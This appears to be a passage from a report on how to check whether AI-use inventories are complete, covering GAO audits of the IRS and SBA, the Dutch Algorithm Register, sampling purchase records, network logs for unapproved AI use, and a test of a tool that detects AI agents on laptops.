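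GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. A tool the IRS built to pick tax returns for research audits now also picks returns for ordinary audits in two other units. The IRS listed it once because the goals were similar, while GAO counted three uses. Another entry combined a program that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code, and GAO would have listed the two separately. GAO would therefore have listed five uses where the IRS listed two, so whether three uses are missing depends on whose way of counting is applied.

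Some fields were blank because the IRS chose to accept partial entries. The team that manages the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and stopped reviewing each entry for quality. Its officials told GAO that they accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit because they preferred a partial entry to none. An audit that only counted blank fields would penalise the IRS for this choice, even though it probably made the inventory more complete.

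To find missing systems, GAO read IRS documents, including some from its other audits of the agency, and then interviewed the officials responsible for systems that seemed to be missing. The inventory omitted the AI that ID.me, a contractor, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly from biometric data. GAO had reported the omission in June 2025, and the IRS then began adding two entries for it. The inventory also lacked several tools that the Criminal Investigation unit uses to gather online information for building cases. The unit's officials told GAO that they planned to submit seven more uses.

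GAO found a third kind of evidence by comparing each project's start date with the date it entered the inventory. Forty-three uses had begun before August 2022 but entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. A system for spotting employees who might be a security threat was in development from November 2022 but entered the inventory only in June 2025. The first public list contained ten uses, so it omitted at least 33 projects that already existed.

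Some of those omissions did not break the rules at the time. The IRS was allowed to leave sensitive uses and some research off a public list, and the definition of AI kept changing. Agencies had to list every regression model, a basic statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024. Officials also said that it took time to tell the whole agency about the requirements. Comparing a later inventory with an earlier one takes little work, because the later one already shows what the earlier one lacked, but it cannot detect a system that nobody has listed yet.

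### The Dutch register and a separate count

Dutch public bodies describe the algorithms they use in the Algorithm Register, a public website that opened in 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) compares the register with the court's own count. The court chose 70 organisations whose work affects citizens and businesses, and asked each to list the AI systems it was using or had tried in the past five years. All 70 answered, reporting 433 systems, of which 22 (5%) were in the register.

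The 5% is the share of all 433 AI systems that were in the register, not the share of those that belonged in it. The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), points out that not every AI system has to be registered, and shows that 141 of the 433 had already ended and another 167 were still experiments. Government policy was to publish all "impactful" algorithms by the end of 2025, and the EU's AI Act was then due to require registration of high-risk systems in 2026. Some Dutch politicians have since quoted the 5% as the share of high-risk systems in the register, which the Netherlands Court of Audit did not calculate.

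How complete the register looks depends on which systems one thinks it should have contained. The court did not say how many of the 22 registered systems were in each group below, so for every group except the first, the table gives the highest share that could have been registered.

| Systems that organisations reported | Number | Share in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All, including ended projects | 433 | 5% |
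| In use or being tried out | 287 | at most 8% |
| In use | 120 | at most 18% |
| High-risk, in use or being tried out | 30 | at most 73% |

The court's count of 433 may itself be too low. The court checked the answers for blank fields but did not test whether they were correct or complete. It also left out military and national security systems, and staff use of chatbots through personal accounts. One organisation told the court that more and more IT products contain AI, so it could easily acquire AI without knowing. A system acquired this way would be missing from both the register and the court's count, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

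The organisations also decided themselves which of their systems were high-risk. The court warned that they had an incentive to choose a lower category, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. Three organisations classified their fingerprint-comparison systems differently, one as minimal, one as limited and one as high risk. These differences may be justified, because the category depends on what a system is used for. But if only high-risk systems must be registered, an organisation that classifies a system too low also removes it from the systems an auditor would expect to find in the register.

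The Dutch interior ministry told parliament in September 2025 that the register had grown to 1,000 algorithms, from 675 at the start of that year (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The ministry decided not to make registration a legal duty for now. It preferred common standards that auditors could check, and it asked the central government's audit service to test the register's quality and completeness.

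Letters from other ministries show how far they had got in moving algorithms from their own inventories to the public register:

- The justice ministry, JenV (2025), reported in July 2025 that it and the asylum ministry had published three high-risk AI systems and had seven still to publish. They had also published 11 impactful algorithms, with another 11 to go. In a letter to parliament, JenV said that both ministries were on course to register all their high-risk systems by the end of the year.
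- The finance ministry, Ministerie van Financiën, planned to finish in 2025 for the tax office and customs, and in 2026 for the benefits office. Customs had published all 48 of the algorithms it had identified for the register. The tax office had dealt with 39 of its 84 and, after merging some, had published 35 entries.
- The economics ministry, Ministerie van Economische Zaken, wanted each of its organisations to publish all high-risk systems by the end of 2025, along with at least one impactful algorithm if it had any. The remaining impactful algorithms were due by March 2026.

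These figures measure a backlog of algorithms that ministries already knew about, so a ministry could clear its backlog and still have unregistered systems that its own inventory had missed. Subtracting one total from another is also risky. The tax office had 35 entries for 39 algorithms, which would suggest that four were missing, but none of the 39 was.

In October 2026 Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, reported in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* that registrations were still incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. It added that the government's guidance on using algorithms was too complex and often unknown to the people it was meant for.

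### Why systems were missing

Audits in both countries mention suppliers. The identity checks and investigators' tools that GAO found missing from the IRS inventory all came from contractors. On its own, this is weak evidence that contracted AI is more likely to be overlooked, because about 80% of the uses that the IRS did list also involved contractors in some way. The officials' explanations are more informative. Those responsible for the ID.me contract had not known that the company was using AI. Others knew about the inventory but didn't realise that it covered AI supplied under a contract.

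The Dutch organisations reported that they had bought 29% of their current systems and developed another 20% with others. Even combined, these shares are well below the IRS's 80%, though the categories differ. Dutch public bodies may build more of their AI themselves, or they may have overlooked some of the AI they bought. Because the figures are self-reported, they are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

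In several cases, the request for inventory entries was too narrow or left out necessary instructions. The SBA asked only its IT leadership. The IRS asked the whole agency but didn't say that contracted AI and law-enforcement AI counted. Officials in IRS Criminal Investigation added that OMB's 2024 rules had been unclear about commercial tools and that the 2025 version was better. In February 2026, while GAO was finishing its report, the IRS updated its policy to say that contracted and law-enforcement AI count, but GAO still wants the agency to say so when it asks staff for entries. IRS procurement officials had also run some keyword searches for AI in existing contracts, using terms from OMB's guidance, but had not examined thousands of contracting documents.

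Criminal Investigation officials also said they might have left out some uses because listing them would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. This is the closest any of these audits came to finding a deliberate omission. GAO did not accept this as a reason to leave the uses out entirely, and suggested a brief, general entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive systems. An auditor with access to both could then check a tool without publicising how investigators use it.

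Staff losses make these problems worse. When the SBA's inventory staff left, the agency lost their knowledge of what had happened in 2024. At the IRS, sudden departures made it harder for the remaining staff to work out which projects were still active. As a result, an inventory can omit new systems and still list inactive ones.

### How many systems were missing

The SBA had published no AI inventory before 2026, so 100% of its reportable uses were missing from the public record, however many there were.

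The IRS audit implies that at least 5% of the agency's AI uses were missing from its inventory in June 2025, based on the 126 uses listed and the seven more that Criminal Investigation promised to submit. The true share could be much higher. GAO interviewed officials in Criminal Investigation and the IT department because it already had reason to think that systems there were unlisted. It did not search the rest of the agency in the same way, so the result can't be extrapolated to other units.

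The findings about the IRS and the SBA can't be generalized to other agencies, because neither agency was chosen at random. Members of Congress asked GAO to review the IRS's use of AI, and the SBA findings came out of a request about small-business contracting. Both agencies also knew, while still compiling their inventories, that auditors were looking at their AI. The SBA published its first inventory 18 months into GAO's audit, and the IRS began adding the ID.me entries because GAO had told it to. An agency that no one has audited may have a less complete inventory.

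A random sample has to be drawn from a list, and none of these agencies had a list of everything it was running. The IRS's contracts come closest. If unlisted uses involve contractors as often as listed ones do, a sample of contracts could reach about 80% of the agency's AI, provided that reviewers can tell from a contract whether it involves AI.

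## Tracing purchases to unregistered systems

Finance departments record what an organisation pays for, even if nobody reported it to the people who keep the AI inventory. A checker can draw a random sample of those records, work out which purchases include AI, and look those purchases up in the inventory.

### How the tracing works

The checker chooses a date for the inventory and a period for the purchases, and then works through five steps:

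1. Collect the contracts, invoices, card statements, expense claims, cloud bills and lists of software subscriptions for the period. Link records of the same payment, and compare the total with the accounts to see whether a source is missing.
2. Draw a random sample of payments.
3. Decide whether each payment in the sample delivers AI that the listing rule covers. An invoice often says too little, so the checker may have to read the supplier's product page or ask someone who uses the product.
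4. Search the inventory for each AI product under its own name, its supplier's name and the department that uses it.
5. Ask the person responsible for each product without an entry to explain why.

Card statements and expense claims can reveal chatbot subscriptions that employees bought without involving the purchasing office. One cloud invoice can cover hundreds of services, and a charge for a language model may appear only in the itemised version.

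The checker should classify the payments before opening the inventory. Someone who has just read the inventory will recognise the products it lists more easily than the ones it omits, so the inventory will look more complete than it is.

The owner may say that the product is listed under another name, is exempt, or was never switched on. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study of public documents, notes that purchase records are better evidence of which models a government body has licensed than of whether its staff routinely use them. A product without an inventory entry therefore counts as an unregistered system only if someone confirms that it was running.

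### How accountants search for unrecorded debts

Tracing purchases resembles how auditors check later payments for unrecorded debts, as in the PCAOB's example. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill calls this the search for unrecorded liabilities and says auditors often test for them extensively. *Audit Of Financial Statement Components*, a polytechnic textbook, includes examining the next period's purchases and payments among the procedures. A later payment is only a lead, because the auditor still has to find out whether the debt arose before the company closed its books.

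In *Concealed Liabilities and Expenses*, a scenario for auditors of US Defense Department agencies, the auditors try to trace sampled transactions to the ledger and notice that some invoices are missing from it. They then ask managers who is responsible for recording transactions and what the procedures are. For an AI inventory, the same questions would help show whether one buyer forgot to fill in a form or the organisation had no form.

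Companies usually pay a debt after it arises, but they often pay for a year's software subscription in advance. A check of a December inventory that used only payments from January onwards could miss a subscription that was paid for that March and was still running. The period checked should therefore include the 12 months before the inventory date, plus a month or two afterwards for cloud services that suppliers bill in arrears.

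### An example with 4,000 payments

Suppose a company made 4,000 software payments in a year, and a checker samples 200 at random. Thirty are for AI systems, and six of these have no inventory entry, even after the checker has spoken to the owners. The estimated share of AI payments missing from the inventory is 6/30, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%.

Scaling the sample up to all 4,000 payments gives an estimate of about 600 payments for AI, about 120 of them for unregistered systems. The 95% interval for the 120 is roughly 45 to 255. That interval is wide because 170 of the 200 sampled payments had nothing to do with AI. To estimate the missing share to within about five percentage points, the checker would have to sample roughly 1,200 payments.

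The 20% is the share of the company's AI payments that went to unregistered products, which can be very different from the share of its AI products that are unregistered. Suppose the six unregistered payments were for annual subscriptions and the other 24 were for monthly ones. Each sampled payment represents 20 payments in the full records, so the six represent 120 products. The 24 represent 480 monthly payments, or 40 products at 12 payments each. Then 120 of 160 AI products, or 75%, would be unregistered. If the unregistered products were the monthly ones and the registered products were the annual ones, the share would be 10 of 490, or about 2%. To estimate the share of products, a checker has to count how often the company paid for each one.

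If the inventory counts use cases, finding one entry for a product doesn't show that all its uses are listed, so the checker has to ask who else uses it.

The estimate also depends on the checker having recognised all the AI in the sample. Suppose ten more of the 200 payments were for ordinary office software with AI built in, and none of the ten products was in the inventory. The correct figure for the sample would then be 16 of 40, or 40%. Such mistakes tend to make an inventory look better than it is, because if a checker doesn't recognise a product as AI, its users probably didn't report it as AI either.

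### What purchase records miss

Some AI systems leave no payment at all, while others leave a payment that doesn't look like one for AI.

| Kind of system | What the purchase records contain |
|---|---|
| Free chatbot account | nothing |
| Model built in-house | staff pay and computing costs |
| Downloaded open model | computing costs, but often no licence fee |
| AI feature added to software already bought | the usual payment for the software |
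| AI that a contractor uses | a contract for the service, which may not mention AI |

A large bill for rented computing might lead a checker to a model built in-house or downloaded, but a small model can run on a computer the organisation already owns. If staff build their own tools on a paid model, the cloud bill will show the model but not necessarily how many tools use it.

When AI arrives as an added feature or through a contractor, the records usually include a relevant payment or contract, but it is hard to recognise. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four US agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements, and found that vendors sometimes introduced AI when the agency had not required it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, acquired software for tracking the maintenance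 of buildings and equipment. The software came with a customer-service chatbot, which officials said the vendor had offered as an extra. GAO also cites medical software with AI capabilities that the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered through an existing GSA purchasing arrangement.

A checker who read an order for maintenance software would have little reason to suspect that the software included a chatbot. If the vendor added the chatbot a year after the purchase, it would not appear in the original contract. The checker would need to read the product's current feature list or release notes, or look at the software itself.

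GAO's 13 cases can't show how often such systems go unregistered. GAO did not choose them at random, and it found most of the civilian ones by searching public AI inventories and news reports. A test of completeness would start from purchases or running systems and check whether the inventory lists them. Agency leaders suggested one recent AI use that was not in the public inventory, but GAO doesn't say whether it should have been there. The most complete inventory then available dated from December 2024, so the use may have been too new to appear in it.

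GAO also found purchases made outside standard contracts. The Defense Department used "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. The Air Force used an agreement with a non-contracting intermediary, the Wright Brothers Institute, to support development of a chatbot. A sample drawn only from standard contracts would omit both.

### What US vendors have to disclose

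A checker's job would be easier if vendors had to declare the AI in what they sell. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) leaves much of this to each agency, which must decide whether any circumstances justify requiring contractors to disclose AI they use in their work. Agencies "should consider", where relevant, requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts.

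OMB's purchasing memo also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI. An agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. OMB's example is a word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling. OMB's separate inventory guidance does count embedded AI, so an agency could follow the purchasing memo correctly and still have no purchasing record that identifies an AI feature its inventory should cover.

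The rules are stricter for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors* (2025) explains that a December 2025 memo requires agencies buying an LLM to obtain enough information to judge whether it meets the government's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The minimum includes an acceptable-use policy and a document describing the model, the system or its data, according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. A checker who finds these documents in a purchase file could tell that the product contains an LLM, but an agency can request them only if it knows it is buying one.

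GSA's March 2026 draft of a contract clause would also have covered AI that contractors used to carry out their contracts, according to JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). The final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, applies only when the government is buying AI. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, the clause excludes tools a contractor uses internally without delivering them to the government or giving it access.

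The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the LLM must be a "material feature" of the product and handle government data. It isn't clear whether a chatbot that comes free with maintenance software would qualify. When the clause applies, vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes the model markedly more biased, less safe or less accurate, but this duty doesn't cover a new AI feature that has none of these effects.

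Agencies can still negotiate broader terms, though this isn't always easy. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had used an existing contract to meet a deadline, which limited the AI terms they could include.

### Searching contract data for AI

Outsiders can try the same method with public contract data. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) searched two US procurement databases, SAM.gov and USAspending.gov, for defence contracts containing terms such as "LLM" and "AI agent", and added news reports and company statements. The study calls its results conservative because many contracts omit technical details that are secret or commercially sensitive. It doesn't report what share of the contracts appear in an inventory, and the combined federal inventory omits the Defense Department anyway.

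*One Bad NOFO* (2025) did something similar with federal grant announcements. It found that the announcements mentioned AI in ways that their summaries and the related spending records did not, and concluded that federally funded AI is probably underreported. It cautions that a mention of AI in an announcement doesn't mean anyone went on to develop or use it. The comparison was with spending records, so it doesn't show how many of these projects an AI inventory would have missed.

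To calculate a match rate, a researcher has to link each contract to the right inventory entry. Incomplete records make this difficult in Europe. *EU Public Procurement Contract Value Prediction* cites an assessment that found supplier registration numbers missing from 86% of procedures in the EU's procurement data. Without a number, the researcher has to match names, which can fail if the contract names a reseller and the inventory names the software's developer. An apparent omission may therefore be a failed match, and an outsider usually can't ask the owner which it is.

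Keyword searches also pick up contracts that have nothing to do with AI. In *One Bad NOFO*, the search returned 633 grant announcements, and manual review reduced these to 407. More than a third of the hits were wrong, some because "machine learning" appeared only in a standard appendix. The error rate may be different for contracts and invoices because they are usually written differently from grant announcements.

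Reviewing the hits won't find documents that the search missed. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, uses keywords to select passages and then has a language model classify them. It matches "AI" only in capitals, to avoid matching words like "Shanghai" and "Chairman". Phrases such as "data analytics" and "advanced analytics" do not select a passage on their own. This may be sensible for annual reports, where such phrases are common and vague, but the same rule would miss an invoice for an "analytics suite" that contains a model.

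### Correcting the errors with a checked subsample

A checker can get a sound estimate from an unreliable classifier by manually checking random samples of both the payments the classifier flags as AI and those it doesn't. If a language model flags 500 of the 4,000 payments in the earlier example, the checker would sample from both those 500 and the remaining 3,500.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
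|---|---|---|
| All payments | 500 | 3,500 |
| Checked by hand | 100 | 175 |
| Found to deliver AI | 80 | 10 |
| Of these, unregistered | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated AI payments | 400 | 200 |
| Estimated unregistered | 40 | 80 |

Each checked payment represents five payments in the flagged group and 20 in the unflagged group. The weighted estimate is therefore that 120 of 600 AI payments, or 20%, went to unregistered systems. A checker who looked only at flagged payments would have found 8 out of 80 and reported 10%. The classifier missed a third of the AI payments, and in this example those were much more likely to be for unregistered systems.

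The smaller counts limit the precision of the correction. Two-thirds of the estimated unregistered payments are extrapolated from four found among the payments the classifier did not flag. Those four could represent about 20 to 200 payments (95% interval). If the checker has time for more manual work, most of it should go into that group, even though nearly all of the payments there will have nothing to do with AI.

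The manual decisions have to be more accurate than the classifier's, or they will repeat its mistakes. If the language model and the checker both rely on the wording of the invoice, both will miss the chatbot in the maintenance software. For the subsample, the checker should look at the product or talk to its users, which is practical for 275 payments but not for 4,000.

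## Network traffic and scans of computers

A free chatbot account generates no invoice, but an employee who uses it at work still sends data from a laptop, usually over the company's network. Networks, computers and cloud services automatically keep records of their activity, known as telemetry. A checker can search these records for AI services and check whether each one is in the inventory.

### One request and the records it leaves

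Suppose an employee opens a chatbot in the browser of a company laptop. Before connecting, the laptop sends the name of the chatbot's server to the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the server's numerical address. If the company runs its own DNS server, the log can show which laptop looked up the name and when. An entry in the log doesn't prove that anyone used the chatbot, because browsers sometimes look up names for links that nobody clicks.

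The laptop then opens an encrypted connection, so the network equipment can't read the letter or the summary. But the laptop usually sends the server's name unencrypted first, because one address can serve many websites. The company can therefore log which service the laptop contacted and how much data went each way. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name as well. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, note that the DNS lookup or the server's address may still reveal the service.

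Many companies also send web traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on and logs them. If staff have to sign in to the proxy, its log can show who made a request as well as which laptop it came from. *Discovering AI Usage with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (Kench, 2026) describes how this works with the products used by a security team at the State University of New York. For each AI service, the dashboard lists the number of users, the users and devices that sent or received the most data, and the amounts. Some proxies can also decrypt the traffic and record what people typed.

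Finally, the employee logs in to the chatbot. If they use a company account, the company's sign-in system usually records the person, the application and the time, but it doesn't record logins with personal accounts.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | laptop, server name, time | whether anyone used the service |
| Encrypted connection | server address, usually its name, amount of data | the person, the program and the purpose |
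| Proxy log | the same, and often the person | the purpose, unless the proxy reads the prompts |
| Company sign-in | person, application, time | any use through a personal account |

### From log entries to systems

A month of logs from a large company can contain millions of entries. To compare them with an inventory, the checker first matches the server names against a catalogue of AI services. Kench filters the dashboard for "Artificial Intelligence" and then for MCP servers, which give AI models access to tools and data. Kench also recommends checking developer tools, because they often have AI built in. The dashboard shows only the last 24 hours by default, so Kench recommends changing the period.

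A tool that identifies services by matching logs against a catalogue cannot find a service missing from that catalogue in any log. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps, for example, has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and cannot discover an application outside it.

The checker then groups the entries by service, user and department. At the company from the first section, four departments use one supplier's model. Its logs might show two server names, one for the supplier's chat program and one for the connection that customer service's own tool uses. With a staff list, the checker could work out that personnel, legal and finance all use the chat program, but not what each department uses it for. If the 25 customer-service agents run on one server, they might look like a single user. The checker would have to ask the departments for these details.

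Sampling individual log entries would favour frequent use far more strongly than sampling invoices favours monthly bills. A program that calls a model every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, while an employee might make ten. It is better to list each combination of service and department that appears in the month's logs and sample from that list.

### What network records miss

An employee can use a free program such as Ollama to run a downloaded model on a laptop, and the model then needs no outside connection. The company's network might record the download, but it won't record the questions the employee asks the model afterwards.

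Laptops are also often used outside the office, where their traffic reaches the company's logs only if software on the laptop sends it through the company's proxy. Traffic from a private phone with its own mobile connection never appears in those logs. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, reports that remote work and personal devices make unapproved AI harder to see. One organisation had observed no unapproved AI and attributed this to blocking AI tools early. However, a block on company equipment can't show whether staff stopped using AI or moved to their own phones.

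AI inside approved software is even harder to spot. When an employee clicks "summarise" in a word processor, the laptop contacts the word processor's supplier, as it does all day. The supplier's server may then pass the text to a model, but the company's log shows only ordinary traffic to an approved product. A list of installed software can help if somebody has labelled the products correctly. In Kench's example, a search for AI categories returned Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ollama, Canva and CapCut. Canva is a design program and CapCut is a video editor, so neither is obviously an AI product.

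Network records also don't show which program on the laptop made a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same model can look identical. Researchers have tried to tell AI agents apart by the size and timing of their encrypted messages. Canale and Soulis cite one method with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Such methods must be trained for each agent and still don't identify the program or the user. Some can also infer the topic of a conversation, which isn't necessary for an inventory check.

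### Whose computers the published figures cover

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the US telecommunications company's annual study of security incidents, includes figures on AI use from telemetry. It reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It defines regular use as accessing an AI platform at least once every 15 days. It also reports that 67% of users access AI platforms from those devices through non-corporate accounts, down from 72%.

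The 45% includes approved use, as Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) makes clear with the words "authorized or not". However, the opening summary of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the same figure as employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI", so anyone who quotes it will overstate how much unapproved use Verizon measured.

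The 67% is closer to what an inventory might miss, but it doesn't measure missing systems either. A company may have listed a chatbot that it lets staff use through free accounts, or forgotten to list one for which it pays for corporate accounts. Verizon also counts people rather than systems. If 45% of a company's employees use the same chatbot for the same purpose, a single inventory entry could cover them all.

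The figures also depend on whose employees were measured. Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors, many of them security companies, and acknowledges that its sampling is biased. Data on subjects other than incidents tend to come from fewer sources. The chapter with the AI figures doesn't name their source. Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction*, a commentary, attributes both the 45% and the 67% to Keep Aware, a security vendor that collects data from browsers and appears on Verizon's list of contributors. If this is right, the figures describe Keep Aware's customers. These companies might have stricter rules than most, or might have bought the product because they already had a problem, so the figures could be off in either direction.

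Changes in who supplies the data could also explain some of the rise from 15% to 45%. Verizon mentions this possibility for the trend in insider breaches, though not for AI use. The report's incident data end in October 2025, so its figures are probably of little use for estimating how many people use AI at work in late 2026.

Verizon also found that at the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. In data from services that watch for leaks, the report found that shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Those services count events, so someone who pastes code into a chatbot twenty times may count twenty times.

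Other vendors' figures need the same care. Akamai's *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security* (2026), which announces a report by another security company, gives a share of AI use in its headline, while Verizon's 67% is a share of users. If a few people with approved accounts generate most of a company's AI use, the company could have a low share of unapproved use but a high share of unapproved users, so neither figure confirms the other.

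Canale and Soulis cite a third vendor, which reports that security teams see only about a third of their organisation's AI. The vendor measured this among customers of its own discovery product. Companies that buy a product to find unlisted AI probably expect to have some, and the vendor decides what counts as AI. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the average inventory is missing two-thirds of its entries.

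Companies such as Censys and Shodan scan the internet by sending requests to public addresses and recording the responses. These scans can count AI servers that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a computer running Ollama without a firewall, but not model servers inside a company's private network or laptops that only send questions to a chatbot. The total therefore measures exposure to the internet and is a poor guide to how many AI systems organisations run.

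The owner of an exposed server is often hard to identify too, because the address may belong to a cloud provider. A company that knows its own addresses can still scan them all and check whether each AI server that responds is in the inventory.

### Scanning the computer itself

Software on a laptop can record which program opened a connection, and it keeps working when the laptop leaves the office. Many companies already have security software that lists installed programs. That list will include Ollama or a commercial coding assistant, but not an AI agent that an employee wrote in a few dozen lines of code. Such a script has no installer or product name and runs inside an ordinary program such as Python, so only Python appears on the list.

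Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint now looks for AI agents running on a computer. It recognises named products, but Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about how it would detect an agent that isn't a product. They wrote a program, Agent Detector, to find both kinds on Windows.

An agent here is software that connects to a language model, repeatedly turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out. Agent Detector uses a simpler test. It treats a running program as a probable agent if the program is connected to a model service and has also started a command shell, a program that executes typed instructions. The detector also reads settings, installed software and the traces Windows keeps of recently run programs.

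The detector recognises the model service using a catalogue with 184 entries for server names and address ranges. Windows lists the numerical address at the other end of each connection but not the name, so the detector has to work out whose address it is. Some providers, including Anthropic, publish a range of addresses reserved for their service, which the detector can match directly. Others share addresses with unrelated websites through a content-delivery network. For these, the detector checks the names the laptop has recently looked up, which Windows stores temporarily in the DNS cache.

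Canale and Soulis compare the traces left by a commercial coding agent, Claude Code, with those left by a home-made one. Claude Code left evidence in all six types of location they examined, including its installation records, settings folders and history. The home-made agent left evidence in two, through a connection to the model service and a command shell.

### A controlled test with 24 programs

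On 9 November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop, the first author's development computer. They used 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, and ran the whole set five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

The synthetic agents did no real work. Most of them contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, which the service refused, and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. They varied in programming language, the provider they contacted and how they reached it. One used a simulated model server on the laptop, and another controlled a browser instead of a shell. The three components were AI software that isn't an agent on its own, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools. The harmless workloads included downloading code, building software and installing a package.

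Each test program ran for eight seconds before observation began and then for another 24 seconds, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. For comparison, three simpler rules were applied to the same programs about once a second. One compared program names with the catalogue. The other two used only behaviour, flagging a program if it had a connection of the type that secure websites use and had also started a shell. One of these two applied only to interpreters, which are programs such as Python that run scripts. The table counts a program as flagged if it was flagged in most of the five runs with ordinary user rights.

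| Method | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The name rule found none of the agents because none was a known product. Both behaviour rules missed the agent that used a local model and made no outside connection, and the agent that used a browser instead of a shell.

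Agent Detector found all 12 agents, but it found two of them in only three of the five runs, and it found only 11 when run with administrator rights. The reported 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 74% to 100%, and even that assumes the 12 were a random sample of agents, which they weren't. Agent Detector raised no false alarms on nine workloads, but by the arithmetic for clean samples, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 28%.

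Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after seeing how it did on some of these cases. An early version flagged one of the harmless workloads, a script that had only inherited a setting for an AI service. The next version missed all four agents whose providers share addresses through a content-delivery network. The researchers first blamed missing administrator rights. When the detector missed the same agents with those rights, they found that it was searching the DNS cache incorrectly. They acknowledge that these five cases show only that the corrections work, not how the detector would do on new cases.

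The detector was also checked against the real software on the laptop. A separate script determined whether each of nine tools should be classed as active, installed, left over from an earlier installation or absent, and the detector agreed on all nine. However, the script looked in the same kinds of places as the detector, so both would miss a tool that left no trace there.

The detector missed three further agents in every run because one finished before the scan, one ran in a separate virtual environment on the same laptop, and one reached its model through a service that wasn't in the catalogue. It also can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud.

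### Behavioural twins

Three of the four harmless workloads that the behaviour rules flagged were what Canale and Soulis call behavioural twins. Each twin is the same program as an agent, except that it contacts a service unrelated to AI. For example, one agent was a Python script that kept contacting Anthropic's model service and sending commands to a shell. Its twin ran the same script with the same shell and timing, but contacted a public index of Python software.

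Any rule that looks only at this behaviour has to treat the two alike. Write β(a) for everything the rule can observe about the agent's behaviour, and β(b) for the same observations of the twin. If the rule f depends only on β, then

β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b)

A behaviour rule can't separate an agent from a twin that behaves the same way, so it must either flag both, which produces a false alarm, or flag neither, which misses the agent. In the test, the two behaviour rules flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none because it also checked who was at the other end of the connection. It treated an address in Anthropic's published range as a sign of a model service, but not the address of the software index.

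Ordinary software can also look much like an agent. Both behaviour rules flagged the installation of a software package, which downloads files and runs commands. Among the laptop's real programs, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but also flagged a code editor and the Windows file manager. If a company used that rule on every developer's laptop, it would probably spend most of its investigation time on ordinary tools.

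The test doesn't rule out identifying agents by their behaviour. A real agent receives its answers from the model a few words at a time, and its next command often follows soon after an answer ends. The two rules didn't use such patterns, and the synthetic agents never received any answers. The researchers also built the twins, so the number of false alarms depends partly on how many they chose to include.

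Identifying the AI service a program connects to, by contrast, shows that the program uses AI but not whether it acts on the model's answers. This may not matter for many inventories, because the listing rule covers simple chat programs as well as agents.

### How often a scan finds an agent

Most of the synthetic agents kept their connection and their shell open throughout, which made them easy to find. Real agents often pause between requests, so one of the 12 called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five seconds.

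Canale and Soulis ran this agent for about seven minutes and scanned 40 times, at random intervals of four to 11 seconds, to measure how often a single scan would catch it. The agent had a connection open at 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it at 15 of the 40 scans, or 38% (95% interval 23% to 54%).

If each scan had a one-in-three chance of finding the agent and the scans were independent, eight scans would find it about 96% of the time. With a 38% chance per scan, the figure would be 98%.

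The main test shows how this calculation can go wrong. With administrator rights, the detector missed the intermittent agent in all five runs, although it scanned three times in each. If those 15 scans had been independent, the chance of missing it every time would have been less than one in a thousand. But the detector's scans came at nearly the same moments in every run, and so did the agent's calls. Whether the detector found the agent depended on whether the third scan began before the agent closed its connection at about 26 seconds, not on administrator rights.

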